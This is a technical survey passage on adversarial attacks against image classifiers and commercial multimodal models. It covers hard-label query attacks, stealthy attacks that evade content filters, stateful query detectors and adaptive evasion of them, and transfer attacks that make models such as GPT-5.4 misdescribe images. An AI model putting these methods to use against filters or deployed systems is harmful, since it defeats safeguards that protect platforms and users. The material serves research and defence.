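Another family of label-only attacks looks for the best direction to leave the original in. For a direction θ, let

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label,

where x is now the original image. The attacker wants the θ with the smallest g. Unlike the label, g usually changes smoothly when the direction changes a little, so ordinary optimisation methods apply.

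OPT, the earliest of these attacks, measures g by binary search, changes θ slightly, measures g again and uses the difference as a slope. Each slope therefore requires another full binary search. Sign-OPT replaces that search with a single query, which tests an image at the old distance g(θ) along the new direction. If the model mislabels the image, the boundary is nearer in that direction; otherwise it is farther. Sign-OPT estimates the gradient of g by adding the probe directions where the boundary is farther and subtracting those where it is nearer. HopSkipJump uses the same arithmetic, so the same square root limits the accuracy of Sign-OPT's estimate.

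RayS is designed for L∞ budgets and doesn't use gradients. Strong L∞ perturbations tend to change every pixel value by the full budget, so RayS considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. It starts with all +1s, flips the signs in one half of the image, and keeps the change if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction. It then tries the other half, then quarters, then eighths. Neighbouring pixels often have gradients with the same sign, so flipping large blocks can make quick progress.

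Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, show that this block search approximates the sign of the gradient, the direction used in the panda attack. The approximation is good only if the errors in choosing blocks stay small. An imperfect approximation can still work, since in earlier score-based work, correct signs for the top 20% to 30% of gradient values were enough for success rates above 70%.

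### Using another model as a starting guess

An attacker who has a surrogate model can compute its gradient and use it as a guess at the target model's gradient. Brunner and colleagues had already done this in *Guessing Smart*, using a hand-set weight for the guess. But the attacker does not know in advance how good the guess is.

Ma and colleagues add the surrogate's direction to the random probes. They can't differentiate the binary search that finds the distance g, so they differentiate the gap between the surrogate's raw outputs at its own boundary. They prove that the result is proportional to the gradient of g on the surrogate.

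The simpler method, Prior-Sign-OPT, gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as each random direction, which can waste a good surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient, far higher than any random direction would have. By the paper's formula, combining it with 99 random directions gives an estimate with an expected cosine of only 0.05, so the attacker would do better to follow the surrogate alone. Prior-OPT uses a few more queries to measure the slope along the surrogate's direction and weights that direction accordingly, so it counts for more when it is closer to the true gradient.

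Surrogates help less in targeted attacks. A direction that leads to "tiger cat" in one model may never reach that class in another, and the attacker then has to pick a substitute class on the surrogate.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, add momentum to the search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a running record of earlier steps and uses it to estimate the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction. A variant, PARS-OPT, also uses surrogate models. They prove that the gap between the current distance and the smallest possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof is for an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that the distance function is smooth and convex, which may not hold for a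 real decision boundary.

They tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer. The mean L2 distances were:

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
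| ARS-OPT, 56-by-56 subspace | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

Momentum alone helped on Swin but not consistently on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT finished slightly behind Sign-OPT. The subspace and the surrogates made far more difference. The order changed in targeted attacks on Swin, where ARS-OPT in the subspace reached 8.3 after 10,000 queries and PARS-OPT with two surrogates reached 12.2.

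The team also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and counted an attack as successful when the typical change was below about 8 brightness levels per value. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, Prior-OPT with two surrogates on 73.4%, and PARS-OPT with the same two surrogates on 78.8%.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) modifies RayS to use fewer queries. RayS uses about ten queries to measure each new distance to within 0.001, but the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. ADBA tests both directions at the same strength. If only one fools the model, that direction is better. If both do, the attacker lowers the strength and tries again, and if neither does, the attacker raises it.

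The best strength to try is the median of the distances that the attacker expects. Each direction then has an even chance of fooling the model, so the two give different results half the time. The expected number of attempts is

1 · (1/2) + 2 · (1/2)² + 3 · (1/2)³ + … = 2,

at two queries each, which makes four. This treats the two distances as independent, which they are not quite, but the measured averages were close, at 3.4 to 3.9 queries. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, about 13/255, and at most 10,000 queries, the median version of ADBA fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of 1,000 photographs, with an average of 686 queries. RayS fooled it on 98.8% with 1,244. On VGG-19, an older classifier, the averages were 198 and 470.

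DPAttack, the method of Liu and colleagues, starts from a better direction than RayS and ADBA, which both begin with all +1s and so brighten the whole picture. Without querying the model, DPAttack measures how much the photograph varies at each frequency, draws noise with the same profile and keeps only the signs of that noise. On ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 for the RayS start and 0.354 for ADBA's. The search then reverses whole runs of equal signs, so that it does not split up the starting pattern.

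The table gives success rates on 200 images per model, again with a limit of 0.05. The CLIP model here is larger than the one Xu and colleagues attacked.

| Query budget | ResNet-50: RayS | ADBA | DPAttack | CLIP: RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
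| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |

DPAttack gains most when queries are scarce, as expected from its better starting point. On commercial image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images at the same limit, with medians of 21 to 23 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, so 21 queries would take less than a second.

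These attacks are untargeted, so even a wrong label close to the right one counts as a success. A change of 13/255 is also often visible. Adversarial training still helps. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, DPAttack succeeded on about half of the images within 1,000 queries.

Targeted attacks are harder to start because most directions never reach the chosen category at any distance. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of the target category with the original image and recorded whether each pixel value was higher or lower. On ImageNet, 10% of the resulting sign patterns led to the target category at some strength, compared with 0.5% of patterns from photographs of other categories. GuidedRay rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to a target photograph to vary the pattern, tests each pattern with one query, and passes the first that works to RayS.

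With an L∞ limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, GuidedRay made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label for 31.3% of images within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000. The next best attack at 5,000 queries, Bounce, reached 69.5%. GuidedRay reached 30.4% on CIFAR-100. It reached 40.2% on ImageNet, but with a limit of 0.2 (51/255), which is more than three times the usual 16/255 and makes the changes plainly visible. Using 30 photographs of the target category instead of one raised the ImageNet success rate to 77.4%.

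GuidedRay improves little on RayS in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. On ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 0.03, both attacks succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries. In targeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, GuidedRay's success rate was 5.7% after 5,000 queries.

### Why query counts rarely compare

A query count means little without the distance that the attacker had to reach. Maho and colleagues define the success rate as

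S(D, K) = the share of images for which the attack gets within distance D in at most K queries.

In the same runs on ResNet-18 with 500 queries, SurFree's success rate was 90% within an L2 distance of 30, 44% within 10 and 23% within 5.

The budget matters just as much, because papers usually average the query count over successful attempts only. In the ResNet-50 test by Liu and colleagues, ADBA averaged 32 queries with a budget of 50, 128 with a budget of 500 and 249 with a budget of 5,000. The average rose because a larger budget let the attack succeed on difficult images, which took more queries. An attack that fails on all the difficult images can therefore have a very low average.

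Rankings can also reverse as the number of queries grows. SurFree got closer to the original than QEBA for roughly the first 3,750 queries, but QEBA then took the lead, and by 10,000 queries its mean distance was 2.1, compared with 2.7 for SurFree. Of the two, SurFree is therefore the better choice for someone with a few hundred queries, and QEBA for someone testing a defence overnight.

Reported results can differ even when two papers use the same distance limit and a model of the same name. The next table compares the results of Wang, Zuo and colleagues with those of Liu and colleagues. Both groups attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

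| Attack | Wang, Zuo and colleagues, budget 10,000 | Liu and colleagues, budget 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 98.8%, average 1,244, median 721 | 100%, average 522, median 263 |
| ADBA | 99.1%, average 794, median 332 | 100%, average 249, median 102 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7%, average 1,220, median 401 | 21.0%, average 210, median 149 |

The smaller budget cannot explain the gap for RayS and ADBA, since both succeeded on every image within it. The gap could come from different model parameters, because developers have released several sets for the ResNet-50 architecture, some much easier to fool than others. It could also come from the number of photographs, which differed between the two teams. ADBA still needed fewer queries than RayS in both tests.

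HopSkipJump's low success rates are more surprising. In its own paper, the L∞ version reached a median distance of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so the distance must have been under 0.05 for more than half of the images. Later teams may have run the L2 version or used other settings. Whatever the reason, the results a competing paper reports for an attack are weak evidence of how well it can perform.

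A fair comparison would use the same parameters, photographs and distance limit, and report success over a range of query budgets. Attacks that start from a known wrong-label image should all start from the same one, as in the SurFree tests. The comparison should also separate attacks that use a surrogate from those that do not, which is why Yuan and colleagues left Prior-OPT out of their benchmark. All these counts weight every query equally, although some queries are much more likely than others to get an attacker caught.

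## Experiments that count the cost of being noticed

Someone who keeps uploading images that a content filter exists to catch may lose their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that the usual query counts ignore this risk. They call a query flagged if the target classifies it as the bad content it exists to catch, whatever the picture really shows. A photo of a puppy is a flagged query if the filter mistakes it for pornography, and a successful adversarial example is never one. They propose that attackers minimise

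cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts the flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Earlier studies in effect set c_flagged to zero.

They ran several existing attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet photographs and treated each photograph's original label as the label for bad content. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 or an L∞ distance of 8/255.

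| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries in its own paper, where the goal was much harder than a distance of 10. At least half of every attack's queries are flagged. Binary searches and HopSkipJump's random probes land on each side of the boundary about equally often, so about half of them are flagged. The share is higher for the Boundary Attack because most of its steps fail. Score-based attacks usually start from the original image, so nearly all their queries before they succeed are flagged.

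### The egg-dropping puzzle

The paper's title refers to a puzzle in which someone with only one egg wants to find the highest floor of a tall building from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. The only safe method is to drop the egg from each floor in turn, starting at the bottom, until it breaks.

An attacker looking for the decision boundary has the same problem. The floors are positions on the line from an image that the filter accepts to the original image, and a flagged query is a broken egg. With 1,024 positions, the options are:

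| Search method | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 10 | about 5 |
| Scan in steps of 32, then one by one | up to 64 | 2 |
| Scan one by one from the accepted side | up to 1,024 | 1 |

The best search method depends on how large c_flagged is relative to c₀. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, the two-stage scan takes about 33 queries on average and the full scan about 512. By the cost formula, halving is then best until c_flagged reaches about 8 times c₀, the two-stage scan is best from there to about 480 times c₀, and the full scan is best beyond that.

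Scanning helps only when the attacker is measuring a distance. Many attacks instead use most of their queries to test whether a new direction is better than the old one. Each test takes a single query with a roughly even chance of being flagged, and the attacker has no safe side to start from. These tests make up all of the Boundary Attack's queries and 93% of those in the L2 version of HopSkipJump, compared with 36% in RayS and 2% in OPT.

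Debenedetti and colleagues therefore saw no easy way to improve the Boundary Attack. For HopSkipJump, they replaced the gradient estimate with OPT's older one, which measures the distance to the boundary in each random direction. This uses more queries overall, but with a full scan each measurement takes only one flagged query and gives a distance instead of a yes or no.

### What the savings cost

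The modified attacks needed 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. OPT improved the most, with its flagged queries falling from 4,975 to 686, fewer than the original HopSkipJump needs. RayS's flagged queries fell from 244 to about 100, but its unflagged queries rose 3.4-fold. Another version of RayS used the two-stage scan and stopped measuring as soon as a new direction was clearly better. It reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.8 and unflagged queries by 8%, so it improves on the original however the two kinds of query are weighted.

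L2 attacks needed many more extra queries for each flagged query they avoided. The stealthiest, a modified HopSkipJump, reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. On ResNet-50, that is about 1.1 million extra queries to avoid about 340 flagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues consider such attacks likely impractical.

Debenedetti and colleagues use platforms' published rules to estimate that a flagged query hurts an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. In 2023, Meta stopped an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while Facebook let users put up to 1,000 photos in an album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations". The estimate is an educated guess, since platforms reveal little about how their filters work, and an account that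 uploads a thousand nearly identical pictures may attract attention in other ways.

They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently labelled as not safe for work. The detector accepts only 8-bit images, so the attack could not measure distances more finely than one brightness level. The original RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median L∞ distance of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The modified version needed 311 queries to reach the same distance, and 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25.

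These numbers of accounts are calculated. The detector's operator sells answers to developers and charges the same for every query, so no accounts were at risk in the experiment. The changes to the pictures were also noticeable, at twice the usual budget of 16/255, though the pictures kept their content. The test does show that an attacker can shift queries to the safe side on a real product, using about 40% more queries in total.

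### Prices between the extremes

The modified attacks assume that unflagged queries hardly burden the attacker, which may be wrong. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, calculate that a million unflagged queries would use up the daily posting limit of about 400 accounts on X. This limit resets each day, whereas a suspension may be permanent. An attacker could therefore use fewer accounts over more days, but would still have to make a million uploads.

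The framework adjusts the attack to any ratio r between the weight of a flagged query and that of an unflagged one. Its search places each query 1/(r + 1) of the way into the remaining interval, measured from the accepted side. If both kinds of query count equally, this is ordinary halving. If a flagged query counts nine times as much, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way in, and as r grows the method approaches a full scan. At a ratio of 1,000, the weighted query total for ordinary halving is about 2.5 times that of this search.

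The framework also moves the centre of HopSkipJump's random probes slightly away from the boundary, into the region that the filter accepts, so fewer probes are flagged. A probe that is still flagged gives more information about where the boundary lies, so it gets more weight in the average.

The paper reports improvements of up to 40%, mainly smaller changes to the image for the same total cost, though some of its results are better. On one classifier, with a cost ratio of 100 and a fixed budget, the framework cut HopSkipJump's median L2 distance from 4.7 to 2.2. With a ratio of 2, the distance only fell from 2.24 to 2.13, because halving is already close to ideal when costs are similar. The framework also beat the stealthy HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues at ratios of 10,000 and above, even when only flagged queries counted. All of these costs are the researchers' assumptions,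 and no platform enforced them.

### Detectors that remember earlier queries

A filter that counts violations checks each image separately. A service can also look for signs of an attack across queries, because an attacker has to send many versions of the same picture. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They point out that successive queries are close together because each step of an attack is small and estimating a gradient takes many samples around one point.

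The best-known detector of this kind comes from Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Comparing a new image with a million stored ones pixel by pixel took them 23 minutes, so Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each image instead:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which erases very small changes.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and takes every run of, for example, 20 neighbouring values. A small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs.
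3. It turns each run into a number with a one-way hash, a function that nobody can practically reverse, combined with a secret value.
4. It keeps the 50 highest-ranked numbers as the fingerprint and compares them with the stored fingerprints. If enough of them match an earlier image, it treats the query as part of an attack.

Two nearly identical images share most of their runs and therefore most of their fingerprints. Blacklight stores all users' fingerprints together, so switching accounts does not help the attacker. It rejects suspicious queries but takes no action against the account, because a determined attacker has other accounts and an innocent user loses only one answer. To save space, the operator clears the stored fingerprints every day or two.

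In the first tests, Blacklight noticed most attacks within two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. But rejecting queries works only if the detector recognises nearly all of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, measured this share on ImageNet photographs for Blacklight, a similar detector called PIHA, and their own method:

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | Query Provenance Analysis |
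|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 35% | 99% |
| SurFree | 5% | 6% | 99% |

Step length is a likely reason for the large differences. HopSkipJump's probes differ by amounts that disappear in the rounding, while the Boundary Attack and SurFree estimate no gradient and take longer steps. Query Provenance Analysis works better because it links each new query to the most similar earlier one and examines the whole chain. Benign images form small, loose groups, while an attack's queries form a large tree of related images.

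Stealthy attacks also lose some of their advantage against detectors that remember past queries. Scanning towards the boundary reduces the number of flagged queries but involves sending hundreds of nearly identical images, which is the pattern these detectors look for. Debenedetti and colleagues say their measure of stealth does not account for such defences.

### False alarms

How often a detector flags innocent users depends on the images they send. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 117,577 photographs of landmarks, many of which show the same buildings, and got no false matches. Stills from a fixed camera cause far more false alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of such stills at each of two image sizes. At its default settings, Blacklight reported an attack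 in all 100 sequences at the smaller size and in 96 at the larger.

They then mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with ordinary photographs and camera stills:

| Detector | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | Innocent share of alarms, CIFAR-10 | Innocent share of alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 91% | 31% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
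| New two-step detector | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |

After tuning, Blacklight raised no false alarms but missed a third to nearly half of the attack queries. The new detector first groups similar images, then checks whether the model's confidence in the original label follows a trend from one query to the next. An attack produces a trend because each query builds on the results of earlier ones. The camera stills showed no trend, so the second step did not flag them.

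Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on a large service. Query Provenance Analysis wrongly flagged 0.04% of benign queries on average. At that rate, a service that receives a million benign images a day would wrongly flag 400 of them. That may be acceptable if the service only refuses to answer those queries, but hardly if it closes the accounts that sent them.

Careful detectors also need time to identify an attack. The two-step detector needed an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, and Query Provenance Analysis needed about 20. DPAttack, the 2026 method that starts from a better direction, succeeded on commercial labelling services with medians of 21 to 23 queries. Neither detector's evaluation included DPAttack, but an attack this short could often succeed before being detected. In the experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, the Square Attack fooled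 an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in 24 of 100 runs before Blacklight detected the attack.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who suspects that a detector is in use can change how the queries look or when they arrive. Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can use the detector's rejections to work out how different the queries need to be. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach, it succeeded in 78% of attempts against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, but in only 4% against Query Provenance Analysis. Lee and colleagues found success rates of 35% and 55% against Blacklight on ImageNet, depending on the underlying attack, and no successes against the similarity check in their own detector within 50,000 queries. Nobody has yet reported a comparable test of an attacker who tries to disguise the trend in confidence, and new defences have often looked strong until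 someone designed an attack for them.

Attackers can also evade a detector with limited memory by spreading their queries over time or mixing them with benign ones. Eykholt and colleagues confirmed that this works against a detector that stores only 50 queries. However, this slows the attack, and an attacker who underestimates the detector's memory alerts the operator.

Attackers can use extra accounts to defeat any detector that keeps a separate history for each user. Keeping one shared history solves this for image attacks, because the images remain similar whoever sends them. Detection is harder when the queries have less in common. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attackers who copy a chat model by collecting its answers through many accounts. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns.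 A monitor that looked for groups of accounts acting together caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

In the main tests, that monitor worked when the attacker held at least 14% of the accounts. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Ordinary customers who ran the same benchmark from several accounts also set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks. The study concerns text, so its percentages do not carry over to image filters. Khilar also cites a 2026 report by Anthropic that attackers had collected its models' answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By comparison, the 12 or 25 accounts in the image filter example would cost an attacker little.

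### Systems that give no answer

Every attack described so far needs a reply to each query, but some systems send none. Eykholt and colleagues give the examples of a hospital that uses a model to spot improper access to patient records and a company that uses one to find malware on its network. Neither has any reason to let outsiders submit inputs and read the results.

An attacker may still get indirect feedback. If malware stops contacting its maker, for example, the company has probably found it. But this signal can take hours or days to arrive and may have other causes, such as someone switching off the computer. A method that needs 300 clean answers would then take months, and each wrong guess about a label would misdirect the search. Eykholt and colleagues complain that attack papers rarely estimate the effect of these delays and errors. Without usable answers, the attacker has to prepare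 the image on another model and hope that it works the first time.

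## Transfer experiments from research classifiers to commercial multimodal models

A transfer attacker sends the target only the finished picture, so a detector that looks for series of similar queries cannot detect the attack. But a picture made to fool one model often has no effect on another.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues dealt with this by training a substitute model on the target's labels, which still required querying the target. Yanpei Liu and colleagues attacked several ready-made models at once in a 2017 ICLR paper. In their February 2026 review, Wang and colleagues credit them with the first ensemble attack, which averages the surrogates' predicted probabilities. Later researchers averaged the raw outputs or the losses instead.

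### From one surrogate to several

Wang and colleagues also ran about a hundred untargeted attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs, their usual budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, a single surrogate, ResNet-50. The table lists success rates for a few of these attacks. VGG-16 is an older classifier built on similar principles to ResNet-50, while Swin and ViT are transformers, with a very different architecture.

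| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Fast gradient, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| Momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Momentum, four surrogates | 99.4% | 100% (also a surrogate) | 65.3% | 32.2% |
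| OPS (many random transformations) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

Taking ten steps instead of one makes the attack almost perfect on the surrogate but worse on every other model in the table. The extra steps overfit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other models do not share. The remaining attacks all try to prevent this overfitting.

Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, so that one unusual gradient cannot turn the search aside. In each round, the attacker computes

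gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁ and xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)),

where g is the running total, μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current image, ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values and α is the step size. The clipping keeps the image within the perturbation budget.

The attacker can randomly transform the image before each gradient calculation by resizing it, padding it, rotating parts of it or mixing in a little of another photograph. This avoids favouring perturbations that work only at one exact pixel alignment. An ensemble attack uses several surrogate models. With four surrogates, the momentum attack succeeded more than twice as often on both transformers as with ResNet-50 alone. OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark, combined transformations with small random changes to the image and reached an average success rate of 91.2%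 over eight classifiers and five defences.

Targeted attacks transfer much less well, even with 300 steps. The plain ensemble attack produced the chosen label for under 1% of images on each of the benchmark's four transformers. L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to combine, reached 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT, but 0.2% on an adversarially trained model.

### Why some perturbations carry over

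Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a change to the input that raises one model's loss tends to raise the loss of the others. If so, an attack should work best when it changes features that many models share, which Wang and colleagues think are mostly in a network's middle layers. Their averages only partly support their conclusion that targeted attacks on these layers consistently beat attacks on the final outputs. The best middle-layer attack, which mixes in features from clean photographs, averaged 37.7%, but another that adjusts middle-layer features averaged 13.3%, slightly below the 14.8% of a simple attack on the final outputs.

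Another explanation is that attacks transfer better when the loss around the finished image forms a broad plateau. Two models' decision boundaries never coincide exactly, so if the loss is high only at a narrow peak, a slight mismatch is enough to restore the correct answer. MEF, an attack that searches for such plateaus, had the highest average among the benchmark's gradient-based attacks, at 77.5%. However, it finds them by combining gradients from many nearby images, and random transformations also average over many versions of an image, so the success of these methods does not settle whether the flatness or the variety matters.

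Earlier research found that perturbations transfer better when the interactions between their parts are weaker. The interaction between two parts is their joint effect minus the sum of the effects each has without the other. Weaker interactions perhaps help because an effect that needs an exact combination of changes is more likely to depend on one model. Building on this finding, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* that their attack lowers the average interaction compared with an ordinary multi-step attack. The proof covers a simplified version without the sign function or the clipping.

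Models that share features can still rely on different parts of a picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) marked the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each of several models, then measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches marked for both divided by the number marked for either. SigLIP, an image encoder, scored 0.16 with one version of CLIP and 0.10 with another, and the multimodal model LLaVA scored 0.11 with each. Two random selections of this size would score about 0.11, so the agreement was close to chance. LLaVA's patches overlapped more, at 0.22, with the regions that best matched a written caption of the picture. An attack that concentrates its perturbation on the patches that matter to the surrogate may therefore miss those the target uses, and Zhang and colleagues concentrate theirs on the regions that match the caption.

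### Comparisons that flatter new attacks

Wang and colleagues compared transfer attacks in the same setting and found that several newer ones did worse than older methods, although papers introducing new attacks usually report beating their predecessors. VMI-FGSM, a 2021 attack that stabilises the gradient, averaged 52.7%, while two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Papers on image transformations had often used gradient-based attacks as baselines. These generally transfer less well, so a new method could look strong without beating other transformation-based attacks.

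The choice of parameters can also distort a comparison, as it may have done for query attacks on ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet parameters in a widely used software library, which were trained on more varied images and are harder to fool. They also advise saving every image as a PNG or JPEG before the test, because some studies skip the rounding that an ordinary image file imposes. Finally, they ask researchers to report how much computation each attack uses, since many recent attacks gain their advantage by calculating several gradients per step instead of the one that older attacks calculate.

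### Making one picture look like another to a model

A multimodal model has no fixed list of labels to attack. Usually, an image encoder converts the picture into a set of numbers called features, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The encoders in commercial models are mostly secret, but several versions of CLIP are publicly available. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce similar features for a photograph and a caption that fits it.

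An attacker can therefore take a source picture, such as a butterfly, and a target picture, such as a person asleep among cats, and look for a small change δ that maximises

(1/M) Σ cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target)),

where fₘ is the image encoder of surrogate m, M is the number of surrogates and the cosine measures how similar two sets of features are. If the commercial model's encoder responds in the same way, the model describes a bedroom with cats to a user who is looking at a butterfly.

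M-Attack, from 2025, does this with random crops of the picture and three versions of CLIP. The title of its paper gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, then among OpenAI's strongest models. In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested it in *One Attack to Fool Them All* and measured much lower rates of 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 36.2% on average across ten commercial models. Their own O-Attack, which used the same three versions of CLIP, reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and averaged 77.1% across the ten.

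### The three stages of O-Attack

Earlier attacks compare images using only the features from an encoder's last layer. Nie and colleagues suspected that this makes the perturbation specific to the surrogate. They ran 1,000 photographs and captions through several models and measured how closely different layers agreed on which items were similar. Some late layers of CLIP matched the text encoder, or the image encoder of another multimodal model, at least as well as the last layer did. O-Attack uses these late layers.

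1. The attacker chooses the layers. For the largest surrogate these are the last 15 image layers and the last 5 text layers, and for the two smaller ones the last 4 and 2. The encoder's own final step converts the output of each layer into features that the attacker can compare with text.
2. The attacker varies the surrogates during the search by randomly switching off parts of them, a technique called dropout. The highest allowed rate rises from 10% to 15% in the largest surrogate and from 5% to 10% in the others. Each step also uses ten random crops.
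3. The attacker looks for a change that works under all these conditions. Three surrogates and ten crops give 30 pairings, and each pairing yields an image score and a text score. The image score measures similarity to the target picture. The text score measures similarity to captions of the target, minus similarity to captions of the source.

For each kind of score, the attacker maximises

mean − λ · variance

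over the 30 pairings, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. A picture that matches the target very well in one surrogate and badly in another therefore loses to one that matches fairly well in all of them. After 300 steps, which take about four minutes on one consumer graphics card, the picture is ready.

All three stages appear to help. On six of the commercial models, the average fell from 81.4% to 71.2% without dropout and to 64.2% without the text scores. With a single surrogate, it was 60.0%, well above M-Attack's average with three surrogates.

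### Results by model and budget

The next table gives success rates for those six models. Zhao and colleagues developed M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack, and also tested how visible such changes are.

| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | O-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% | 40% |
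| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 83.2% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 79.7% | 25% |
| Average | 39.7% | 69.2% | 81.4% | 47.7% |

Much of the success depends on the larger budget, at which people often notice the changes if they look for them. At 8/255, O-Attack still worked on nearly half of the images, while M-Attack averaged 12.2%. The rates at 8/255 are less precise. Each model's rate is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 images per model, compared with 1,000 in the main test.

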